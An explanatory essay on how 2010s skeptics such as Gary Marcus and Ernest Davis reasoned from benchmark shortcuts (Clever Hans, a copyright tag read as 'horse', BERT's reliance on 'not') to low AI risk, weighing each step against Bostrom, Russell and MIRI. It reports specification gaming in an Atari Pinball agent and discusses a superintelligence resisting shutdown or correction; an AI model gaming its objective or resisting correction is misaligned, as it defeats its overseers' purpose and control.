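# The 2010s skeptics' argument from benchmark shortcuts to low AI risk

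## Clever Hans, benchmark shortcuts and the argument built on them

During the 2010s, neural networks began to match or beat people on standard tests of image recognition, game playing and reading, but researchers kept finding that some of these systems got their right answers from accidental cues in the test material. Several scientists drew on such findings to argue that AI was much further from human-like intelligence than its scores suggested. They included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Melanie Mitchell, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Some of these skeptics went on to discount the warning, made prominent by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a sufficiently capable AI could cause civilization-scale harm, up to human extinction.

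Researchers call the habit of getting right answers from an unintended cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse.

### The horse that could count

Hans was a horse in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century whose owner, a Mr. von Osten, had spent years teaching him. Hans appeared to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical tones by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission that included two zoologists, a psychologist, a horse trainer and a circus manager examined him and found no trickery, according to the course provider FutureLearn. This was correct, since von Osten sincerely believed Hans had these abilities. The commission passed the case to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst, who describes the tests one by one in *Clever Hans*.

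Pfungst's main method was to ask Hans each kind of question under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. When the questioner could see the numeral on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials, compared with 8% of 49 trials when nobody could see it. Shown a card with an 8 on it, he tapped fourteen times when von Osten didn't know the number and eight times once von Osten knew it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of the same 31 when the questioners knew the answers.

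Pfungst then tested how the answer reached Hans. He fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of his sight. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten and found the signal. After asking a question, von Osten bent slightly forward without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. At the right number of taps, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Blackman recounts in *He can do almost everything but talk* that by 1907 Pfungst had established that Hans answered correctly only when the questioner also knew the answer.

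Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders for the tests, and Hans, who strained to see the questioner, may have been able to see past them. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had. He answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials, and Pfungst pointed out that anyone who counted them as blind trials, as von Osten had done, would conclude that the horse needed no visual signs. A badly designed control can therefore make a false claim look confirmed. Hans did have a remarkable skill, but it was noticing movements that a commission of experts had overlooked, not doing arithmetic.

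### Shortcuts in machines

Deep learning, the method behind most of the successes of the 2010s, builds a neural network, which is a chain of many layers that each multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers and pass the results on. A training procedure runs labelled examples through the network and repeatedly nudges the numbers until the outputs match the labels, so nobody writes rules for recognizing a cow.

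Researchers measure how well a trained network works, and compare it with other systems, using a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score. Typically they collect a large amount of material and split it at random into training and test sets. The test questions are therefore new to the network, but they resemble the training questions statistically, including in ways that nobody has noticed. Outside the benchmark, the system may face a distribution shift, a difference between the data it trained on and the data it now has to handle, such as X-rays from another hospital or cows on a beach.

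Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the standard definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to carry over to harder conditions such as real use. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or the object's position. All three do well on test pictures made the same way, so you cannot tell from an ordinary test score which one the network learned. When the experimenters moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. A convolutional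 network, the type commonly used for images, could not have learned this shortcut because of how it is built. Whether a system learns a given shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

The same pattern appeared outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognized cows on grass but missed them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector whose performance dropped on scans from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

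These two cases differ in origin. In the terms of the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the grass is a world-induced correlation, since cows really do stand on grass more often than on sand, while a mark that appears in one category of a dataset by accident of collection is sampling-induced. More data may remove the accidental correlation but not the one between cows and grass, and Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not vanish when a dataset merely grows by some orders of magnitude.

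A network learns such a rule mostly because nothing in its training discourages it. The labels don't indicate why a picture counts as a cow, and the usual training objective lets a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works, such as the presence of grass if grass is easier to detect than cows.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that machine learning researchers should never attribute a result to a high-level ability if it "can be adequately explained by shortcut learning". They adapted this rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes when lower ones would account for it. They illustrate the rule with laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish fine shades of colour in a maze but were smelling the paint.

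The rule is about evidence, and Geirhos and colleagues add that they do not mean that deep networks cannot acquire high-level abilities. It can also mislead when people apply it in one direction only, because a poor test can hide an ability as well as make one seem present. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares Hans with the opposite mistake. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because dogs failed a test in which the experimenter moved a treat inside a container. Researchers later found that the container itself distracted the dogs, and other tests now suggest that they have the ability. The machine equivalent is arithmetic with large numbers, which language models often got wrong partly because their software splits the digits into awkward chunks before the model receives them.

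Shortcuts persisted after the 2010s, at least in medicine. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of speech recordings in clinical research, describes image models for detecting COVID-19 that performed just as well when researchers covered the lungs in the X-ray. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), audits have repeatedly found similar failures in highly accurate models.

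### A copyright tag that meant "horse"

One of the best-known machine examples of the Clever Hans effect comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes small patches of an image statistically and feeds the summary to a simple linear classifier. The two scored almost the same on the category "horse", with 81.60 out of 100 for the deep network and 80.45 for the older system.

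To find out what each score rested on, the researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's output, for example the strength of its verdict "horse", and works backwards through the calculation. At every stage it divides the verdict among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed, until every pixel holds a share. The shares add up to the original output:

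$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for image $x$, and $R_p$ is pixel $p$'s share of that output. Colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector system's mostly highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

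A heatmap only suggests what a classifier relies on, so the researchers tested this by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector system no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the system classified that as a horse. Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the deep network's output.

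The case is often told as a story about deep learning, but the deep network was the system that passed. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed its success partly to earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that included zebras and several kinds of cat. This training had given the network features that the tag could not easily displace. But the network had a different shortcut. Because going through heatmaps by hand is slow, the team wrote a procedure, spectral relevance analysis, that sorts thousands of them into clusters, each representing a different way of reaching the same classification. For the Fisher-vector system, it found four ways of recognizing a horse: the horse with its rider, the hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and the tag in either of two positions. For the deep network, it found an unusual cluster among the aeroplanes. The software had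 padded each picture to make it square, and the network had begun to use the padding, which in aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue sky. People had already looked over the heatmaps for all twenty categories and missed this.

The same team examined networks that had learned to play Atari video games, where the game's score serves as the test. In Breakout, the network learned to dig a tunnel along the side of the wall and send the ball through it, as good human players do. In Pinball, it did not use the flippers. It moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch for as long as the game ran. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Lapuschkin and colleagues classed such cases as a matter of AI safety, and Geirhos and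 colleagues also treated them as shortcuts. So from early on, people used the same evidence both as a reason to think AI was weak and as a reason to worry about it.

### BERT and the word "not"

The other standard example concerns language. BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained it further on a benchmark in which each item presents a claim, a reason, and two candidate assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The candidate assumptions are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". Working out that the first is correct takes some knowledge of what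 Google is, how web redirects work and what a monopoly requires.

BERT's best run got 77% right, while people without training on the task averaged 80% and trained people 91%. Niven and Kao doubted BERT's result because it had been given none of the background knowledge that the task seemed to need, so they looked for cues in the wording. The strongest was the word "not". It appeared in just one of the two candidates in 64% of the items, and in those items that candidate was right 61% of the time. They also found many weaker cues.

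Niven and Kao checked in two ways whether BERT was using such cues. First they deleted the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the two candidates alone. With no argument to assess, a system that understands arguments should have to guess, but BERT's best run reached 71%. They attributed the remaining six points of its best score on the full task to cues in the reasons and claims. This is plausible, though it relies on adding up the best scores of separate runs.

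Their second check gave much stronger evidence. For every item they wrote a twin with the claim reversed ("Google is a harmful monopoly"), so that the formerly wrong candidate became the right one. Every cue word then went with the right answer exactly as often as with the wrong one, while the reasoning was just as difficult as before. On this version BERT averaged 50%, the same as guessing, and its best run got 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

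Other models did little better. Later in 2019, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on the balanced items in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*. Without extra training, they checked which version of each passage a model assigned the higher probability. The models scored 50% to 60%, compared with 91% for people.

Niven and Kao's conclusion is fair for the system they tested. But they also call BERT "a very strong learner", because it had learned when to ignore "not" and use subtler cues. BERT had only 1,210 training items, and following cues helped it answer them. The result does not settle whether a system that follows a cue also lacks the ability that the cue replaces.

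*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes training Qwen3, a recent language model, on 1,119 multiple-choice questions, each with a cue that always pointed to the correct answer. When tested with cues that pointed to wrong answers, the model scored 2.8%, far below chance. With no cue at all it scored 86%, about five points below a version trained with an unreliable cue, so it could answer most of the questions but followed the cue anyway. The 2.8% score alone could be mistaken for evidence that Qwen3, like Hans, could do nothing but follow cues. A test with misleading cues shows what a system relies on, but it doesn't measure what the system can do. Pfungst exposed Hans with the equivalent of the cue-free test, using a questioner who did not know the answer.

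### The danger in dispute

The skeptics were disputing the claim in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", which Gallow quotes and examines in *Instrumental Divergence*. Superintelligence here means a system far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The book draws this conclusion from two much weaker theses, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will* and the book made widely known. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping the final goal unchanged, serve almost any final goal.

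Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*, reached a similar worry from engineering practice. He argued that AI researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective that people specify, and people cannot specify what they want completely or correctly. An ordinary machine with a slightly wrong objective is a nuisance, but a superintelligent one would pursue that objective with great skill. It would also resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because a machine that is off cannot achieve its objective. An article from the Future of Life Institute cites Russell's comparison with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and adds its own example of a household robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and uses the cat.

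Both versions require a highly competent AI, though not a malicious one, and evidence of shortcuts seemed to cast doubt on that competence.

### The argument in four steps

Put together from the various writers, the skeptics' argument runs like this:

1. Neural networks earned many of their high scores through shortcuts.
2. So the systems lacked the understanding that the scores seemed to demonstrate.
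3. So general AI, a system able to handle most intellectual tasks that people can, was far off, or would need methods other than deep learning.
4. So the risk of catastrophe from AI was low, or did not yet deserve attention.

Few writers asserted all four steps. Geirhos and colleagues defend the claim about scores but expressly decline to draw conclusions from it about what networks can become. Niven and Kao go as far as denying understanding, but only for one model on one task. Marcus's tests of how well trained systems perform under changed conditions, and Mitchell's example of a classifier that relied on blurred backgrounds, bear on the first two steps. Marcus's and Mitchell's conclusions about time and danger are a separate matter. Others reached the fourth step without the first, using arguments that don't depend on how a network passes its tests. Some of the skeptics Russell answers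 argued that superhuman AI was too distant to worry about, or that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built one in.

Each step can also fail even if the others hold. Whether a high score came from a shortcut has to be checked for each system, since two classifiers with almost the same score on the horse pictures had reached it in quite different ways. Even a system proven to use a shortcut may not lack understanding. Qwen3, for example, scored 86% without the cue. And even if BERT understood nothing about arguments in 2019, that is a fact about one model in one year. Concluding that general AI is "far off" requires a further premise about how quickly such failures disappear, either through scaling (more data, more computation, larger networks) or through some new idea. The alternative conclusion of step 3, that general AI needs other methods, doesn't imply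 a date, because nobody can say in advance when another method will be found. It also gives no reason to expect that a system built by other methods would be easier to control.

Step 4 concludes both that a catastrophe is unlikely and that it does not yet deserve attention, two claims that people in the debate often blurred. The second is about priorities, and it depends on how long the preparations would take as well as on how far away the danger is. The step also assumes that only a system with general understanding could do great harm.

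The argument depends on all four of its steps. Someone who is 80% confident of the first step, and 80% confident of each later one given those before it, should be only about 41% confident that all four hold (0.8⁴). A failed step would not show that the risk is high. A person might reject the whole argument about shortcuts and still think catastrophe unlikely, for instance because they expect that making AI systems pursue what people intend will be manageable. But they could no longer cite the copyright tag or BERT's chance-level accuracy as the reason.

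## Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis: deep learning is not enough

Marcus, a psychologist who studied how children learn language, doubted neural networks before deep learning. In the 1990s he ran small experiments to show that they generalize differently from people. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, worked on commonsense reasoning, which means getting a program to draw the everyday conclusions that people draw without noticing. The two largely agreed about what deep learning lacked, and in 2019 they published a book about it together. Their opinions on the danger from AI mostly did not come from this criticism, and in 2014 they disagreed about whether anyone knew how to control a capable machine.

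### Copying even numbers

In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks on a very simple task, returning whatever number they received. Marcus (2018) returned to this experiment in *Deep Learning* because he thought it still explained what was wrong with much larger networks.

The networks received each number in binary, where the places stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 12 is 1100 and 15 is 1111. Each place had its own input unit and output unit. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers. They copied the even numbers from training, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, and some new ones, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd numbers. Given 15, a network output 14.

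| Number | Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0100 | 0100 | in training |
| 12 | 1100 | 1100 | in training |
| 14 | 1110 | 1110 | new, even |
| 15 | 1111 | 1110 | new, odd |

The digits show why. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so the last place never varied during training. Training changes each connection in a network by an amount

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\,x$$

where $x$ is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection, $\delta$ measures how much the unit at its end contributed to the error, and $\eta$ is a small constant that sets the pace. For the last input unit, $x$ was 0 in every example. The connections leaving it therefore changed by exactly 0 and kept the random values they had started with. The last output unit had a target of 0 in every example, so training only ever pushed its output down, until it gave 0 whatever the rest of the network was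 doing. When 15 came in, the last input unit switched on for the first time, its signal passed through connections that had learned nothing, and the last output unit stayed off.

Marcus tried adding more units between input and output, and more layers of them, but neither helped. This also follows from the formula, because extra layers in the middle make no difference when an input or a target is always 0.

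Marcus describes the failure in general terms using the idea of a training space, the region that the training examples occupy. Each four-digit binary number corresponds to a corner of a four-dimensional cube. The eight even numbers all lie on the face where the last coordinate is 0, and the odd numbers lie on the opposite face. A network trained on even numbers can handle a new even number by interpolation, which is generalizing among cases like those seen in training. Handling odd numbers takes extrapolation, which is generalizing beyond such cases. Marcus found that his networks could interpolate but not extrapolate.

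Both "return the number" and "return the number with its last digit set to 0" fit the network's even-number examples perfectly, just as both shape and position fit the pictures of stars and moons. The network learned the second rule, which is a shortcut in the same sense, because an ordinary test on held-back even numbers would never have exposed it. People choose the first rule without hesitating. Marcus argues that this is because they represent a relation between variables, "the output is the same as the input", which holds for any input. He illustrates this with an invented word, "schmister", for a sister aged over 10 and under 21. After hearing the definition once, you know whether you have any schmisters. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 1999, even seven-month-old babies picked up an abstract pattern from two minutes of made-up speech and recognized it in new words.

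The experiment shows only that one kind of network, trained in one way, prefers the wrong rule. A network that applied the same copying step to every digit would get 15 right, because what it learned about the first three digits would carry over to the fourth. Marcus acknowledged that convolution does something like this for images, by guaranteeing that a network treats an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, but said the solution was not general. Another remedy is to train on some odd numbers. Marcus acknowledged this too, as a way to broaden the training space, and thought it worked better for pictures than for language.

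### From Breakout to general AI

By 2018 networks had millions of connections, and Google's DeepMind had trained them to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In December 2014 Marcus had written in the *Wall Street Journal* that computers could land aeroplanes but lacked a teenager's ability to learn a new video game. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) countered that DeepMind's software had mastered Pong, Breakout and Enduro. A widely shared video went further, claiming that after 240 minutes of training the Breakout system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best way to win.

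Marcus answered the video in his 2018 paper. He drew on work by Kansky and colleagues at the startup Vicarious, who tested a later and more efficient DeepMind system on slightly altered versions of Breakout. The system failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that it had no concept of a paddle or a wall and had only learned what to do in particular, heavily practised situations. He argued that crediting it with more was what psychologists who study animals call an overattribution. His own startup, Geometric Intelligence, had found similar failures in a slalom game.

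Vicarious was promoting a rival method that coped with several of the altered games, though Marcus notes that it apparently lacked the DeepMind system's ability to learn many different games. The DeepMind system's failure on the altered games still shows that its skill was narrow. Tunnelling could still have been a genuine strategy within the game as the system knew it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later saw that strategy in their heatmaps.

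For language, Marcus relied on Jia and Liang (2017), who tested systems on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. One system read a passage about the quarterbacks Peyton Manning and John Elway and correctly identified Elway as the winner of Super Bowl XXXIII. When Jia and Liang added an irrelevant final sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered incorrectly. Across sixteen models, such additions cut mean accuracy from 75% to 36%.

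This demonstrates step 1 of the skeptics' argument fairly cleanly, because the added sentence doesn't change the right answer and a careful reader would ignore it. It is weaker evidence for step 2. BERT fell to the level of guessing when Niven and Kao removed its cues, but these models stayed well above that level, since marking words at random in a SQuAD passage would score far below 36%. They kept about half of their correct answers, so part of how they processed the text still worked despite the added sentence.

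Marcus added similar results from other research. Lake and Baroni had found in 2017 that networks handled new sentences that differed little from the training sentences, but failed when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically. Image classifiers had mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle and defaced stop signs for speed limit signs. But Marcus had no experiments to report on common sense. He listed questions from a 2015 article he wrote with Davis, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He said that as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer them with deep learning, and he took this as a sign that the problem needed other tools. The lack of attempts did not show that deep learning would fail, so this part of his case rested on his theory of what deep learning does.

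Marcus's theory is that the data hunger, the fooled classifiers and the poor transfer between games all come from the problem he had found with the odd numbers. Networks do well close to their training data and break down further out. Handling language requires them to go further out, because people keep producing new sentences. Marcus wrote that deep learning had "as yet" no general way to generalize beyond the training space, and that for this reason more than any other, reaching general AI would require "different kinds of solutions".

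The words "as yet" limit this claim to the state of the field in January 2018. The argument also depends on how much of what people want from a machine lies outside the training space. Marcus wrote that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, and that problems arise because data are never infinite. But a developer needs only enough varied training examples that most real questions fall somewhere between them, and nobody in 2018 knew how much data that would take.

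Marcus did consider dropping the human labels and training a system to predict what comes next, such as the next frame of a film, which would let networks use far more data. He thought this useful but not an advance towards open-ended inference, because the systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. Large language models learn in much this way, by predicting the next word of a text, so later events tested this part of the paper most directly. Marcus later tested those models himself and bet on what they could not do.

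In 2018 Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many, good for perception, and combine it with symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programmers write explicit rules over symbols. A program with the line "output = input" copies 15 as easily as 14, because the rule mentions no particular number. Marcus admitted that symbolic systems had often been brittle too, and blamed this partly on the scarce data and weak computers of their day.

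All this supports the first two steps of the skeptics' argument and half of the third, that general AI needs methods beyond deep learning. It does not support the other half, that general AI is far off. Marcus suspected that deep learning was "approaching a wall", but he didn't say when something better would arrive. He wrote that "major progress might quickly follow" if systems could set their own goals and solve problems at an abstract level, as children do when they invent a task for themselves. Systems that set their own goals would be unlikely to ease Bostrom's concerns.

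### Worried, but not yet

The 2018 paper deals with catastrophic risk in a parenthesis, where Marcus wrote that there are serious fears about AI besides the apocalyptic ones, which still seemed, for now, to be the stuff of science fiction. He gave no argument for this, and none of his ten criticisms of deep learning leads to it. The risks he discussed at length were that inflated promises would cause another collapse in funding, like the one in the 1970s, and that researchers would get stuck refining a limited family of methods.

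Marcus had taken the danger more seriously four years earlier. In late 2014 Stephen Hawking suggested that AI might threaten the human species, and Elon Musk compared developing it to "summoning the demon". That December, in his *Wall Street Journal* essay *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, Marcus granted that they had a point. According to a summary from the time, he placed the threat to human existence many decades away and said that people should worry sooner about handing power to automated systems such as stock-trading programs and self-driving cars. He proposed laws on risky uses and more money for program verification, which means proving that software does what it should.

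He was blunter that month in an interview with the economist Russ Roberts, EconTalk's *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2014). Roberts asked why so many people had suddenly become afraid of AI, and Marcus replied, "I actually think we should be worried" (the blog Afflictor reproduces the passage). He expected nothing very exciting within ten years, and thought that machines with the flexibility of human intelligence were decades or perhaps centuries away. But he said that "nobody really knows downstream how to control the machines", and that people were going to give them more and more control.

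Marcus said that a program's danger depends on what it is connected to. A coding error in a phone game crashes the phone, but an error in a program with access to the stock market can lose a company a hundred million dollars in minutes, which he said had happened a couple of years before. Programs that run trains could do physical damage. None of these programs understands anything. In the fourth step of their argument, the skeptics assume that great harm requires general understanding. Marcus's examples suggest otherwise, although losing money on the stock market is far less harmful than ending civilization.

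Marcus didn't accept Hawking's version either. He assumed that machines would eventually be smarter than people, but doubted that this settled what they would do, since computers had so far been indifferent to human affairs. So in 2014 he accepted that general AI was far off but didn't think this was a reason to ignore it. He had taken the same position in an earlier essay, *Moral Machines*, which called the need to give machines a sense of morality "more and more urgent". He told Roberts that an editor at *The New Yorker* had advised him not to write about the subject because it would sound like science fiction.

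By 2018 he was using that phrase himself. "For now" makes the two positions compatible, since a danger can be both real and decades away, but his priorities had clearly changed. *Behavioral Scientist*'s undated interview with him is headlined "Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI", and its introduction describes him as urging people to stop focusing on apocalyptic scenarios. Readers could easily take that to mean the catastrophe will not happen, but he did not argue for that in the writings up to 2018.

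### Davis reviews Bostrom

Davis (2014) addressed the danger itself in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his October review of Bostrom's book. He praised the first three chapters, on how superhuman intelligence might come about, as the best survey he had seen, but found serious flaws in the rest. Davis supposes that someone has built a machine as intelligent as a person and asks whether disaster would follow. He does not discuss shortcuts, benchmarks or deep learning.

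Davis first objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without any practical limit. Bostrom wrote equations for its growth, and in one illustration it becomes infinite after 18 months. Davis says that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but that his expectation of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence depends on it. Memory size and processing speed are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. A faster machine only saves time, because a machine ten times slower can do the same things in ten times the time.

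Davis also doubted that more intelligence brings proportionally more power. Bostrom had noted that a fairly small increase in brain size from apes to humans had spectacular results. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be like an elephant to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no ability to control the mouse.

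The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that works on the control of advanced AI, replied in February 2015. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions, but argued that it attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than he had made. Bostrom had said that his equations were only illustrations and that intelligence cannot be infinite.

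According to MIRI, the argument also works without a single scale. The philosopher David Chalmers had put it in terms of programming ability: if people can build a system that programs better than they do, it can build one that programs better still, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming. This version avoids Davis's objection to the equations, but it depends on whether a machine that gets better at programming also gets better at strategy or persuasion, and how fast. That is an empirical question, and Bensinger listed it among several that remained open.

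The reply is stronger on speed. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Davis is right that the slower thinker would get there eventually, but in a conflict it would not have that time. How much speed matters depends on how much of the work is thinking. Bensinger conceded that if a discovery requires building a particle accelerator first, the construction limits how fast it can be made, which would also give people more time to notice what the machine was doing.

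### Knowing what is right and doing it

The other half of the review concerns ethics. Bostrom thought it extremely hard to give a machine human values, because a programmer would have to define them in code. Davis thought it "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom's superintelligence is supposed to be a master at manipulating people, which requires knowing what they consider right and wrong. Such a machine would therefore already understand human morality, and Davis found it hard to see what technical difficulty remained in making it act accordingly.

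Davis proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine cannot influence their opinions, and having it read their biographies. It would then be instructed not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis offered this only as a minimum standard to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving anyone, not as a theory of ethics. He wanted the standard to stay fixed. Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence might discover a better morality than ours, but Davis thought this very dangerous because it might conclude that the world would be better without people. He would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 1700. Marcus had taken the opposite view in *Moral Machines*, where he hoped for machines that could make moral progress of their own and get past the limits of the early twenty-first century.

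MIRI's main objection is that understanding a morality does not make anyone follow it. You can learn what motivates a stranger without coming to want the same things. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this point. Davis's reasoning explains how a machine could know what people disapprove of, but not what would make it care.

Bensinger had a second reason for treating ethics differently from other unsolved problems such as computer vision. Researchers can easily tell whether a vision system is improving, and one that sees badly is less useful and less powerful. People disagree about ethics, so progress is harder to check, and a machine with bad values may be just as powerful as one with good values. Developers also can't just ask a superintelligence to solve the problem, since they would first need a reason to trust its answer. He found the idea of consulting the dead interesting,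 and noted that Bostrom also wanted to tie a machine's values to something at a fixed moment in time. But if developers write the rule before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "admirable" and "disapprove" in code, and if they wait until it understands those words, they need it to be obedient already.

Davis thought any machine should also have an off switch, in case the ethics failed. Since people build the machine, he argued, they can put a device inside it, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade on a signal. He called this "very easily done". Bensinger answered briefly that shutdown buttons also need supporting work, including ways to keep a machine from resisting correction and to preserve its safeguards when it modifies itself. Davis had thanked Marcus for his comments on the review, but two months after it appeared, Marcus told Roberts that nobody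 knew how to control the machines.

The review is less dismissive than its tone suggests. Davis wrote that a general AI is "potentially dangerous", that power grids and nuclear weapons should be run by conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand well, and that he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. He mentioned timing only in brackets, where he added that fortunately such rules would not need to affect any research in the foreseeable future. Davis therefore argues for the fourth step almost entirely without the first three, and a reader's view of how much neural networks understand doesn't settle whether to side with him or with MIRI.

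### The book and the interview

Marcus and Davis brought the two lines of thought together in *Rebooting AI*, published in September 2019. They argued that a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* did not mean that superintelligent machines were close, because such successes came in closed systems with fixed rules. In a sentence from the book quoted in PrometheusRoot's *Rebooting AI*, they wrote that their biggest fear was that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", not that machines would turn people into paper clips.

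Marcus and Davis (2019) illustrated their point in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, a *New York Times* essay from the same month. Amazon's facial recognition system compared the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police photographs and reported 28 matches, all of them false. When they asked Google whether George Washington owned a computer, none of the first ten results gave the answer, though working it out requires only two dates and the idea that one came before the other. They blamed the systems' lack of any grasp of time, space and causality.

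Marcus and Davis thought that Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paper clips came from imagining the mindless systems of the time with more power. They argued that a system that only calculates correlations cannot form an idea of harm, whereas one that understood time, space and causality could follow a general instruction, such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. People could therefore safely either keep the existing kind of AI and restrict what it may do, or build a kind that really understands, and Marcus and Davis wrote that anything else "would be too risky".

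The second option repeats Davis's inference that a system that understands a rule will follow it, so the objection from 2015 applies again. A system could also fall between the two options, capable enough to be useful but not reliable enough to trust. Companies could give such a system wide powers, and the essay gives no reason to expect that they won't. It supports the claim that people can avoid catastrophe if they choose well, which is weaker than the claim that catastrophe is unlikely.

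The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust* includes an excerpt from the book. In it, Marcus and Davis hoped to meet the condition by having AI developers work like other engineers, who build a lift for five tons if they expect it to carry half a ton, and who add backups and fail-safes because they know they cannot foresee every fault. In a warning similar to Bostrom's, they wrote that robots that alter and improve themselves in unknown ways would open people to "unknown danger". They wanted extreme care in any research on robots that design other robots, but saw "few risks in the current regime".

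In the interview that accompanies the excerpt, Marcus said that no physical law prevents machines with minds more powerful than ours, but he expected people to remain in charge unless something fundamental changed. He reasoned that machines follow their programs, and that calculators beat everyone at arithmetic but have shown no interest in taking over society. But calculators don't pursue objectives in the world, and Russell's argument needs only a machine that skillfully pursues a badly specified one. In 2014, Marcus had told Roberts almost the same thing about computers' lack of interest, as a reason to doubt Hawking's certainty, but had still concluded that people should worry.

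In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis told the researcher Robert Long that August that he would be surprised if AI matched people across the board within 50 years. He thought it fairly likely that people would use AI to cause serious harm, but saw less than a one in a hundred chance that AI acting on its own would become one of our major problems within 200 years.

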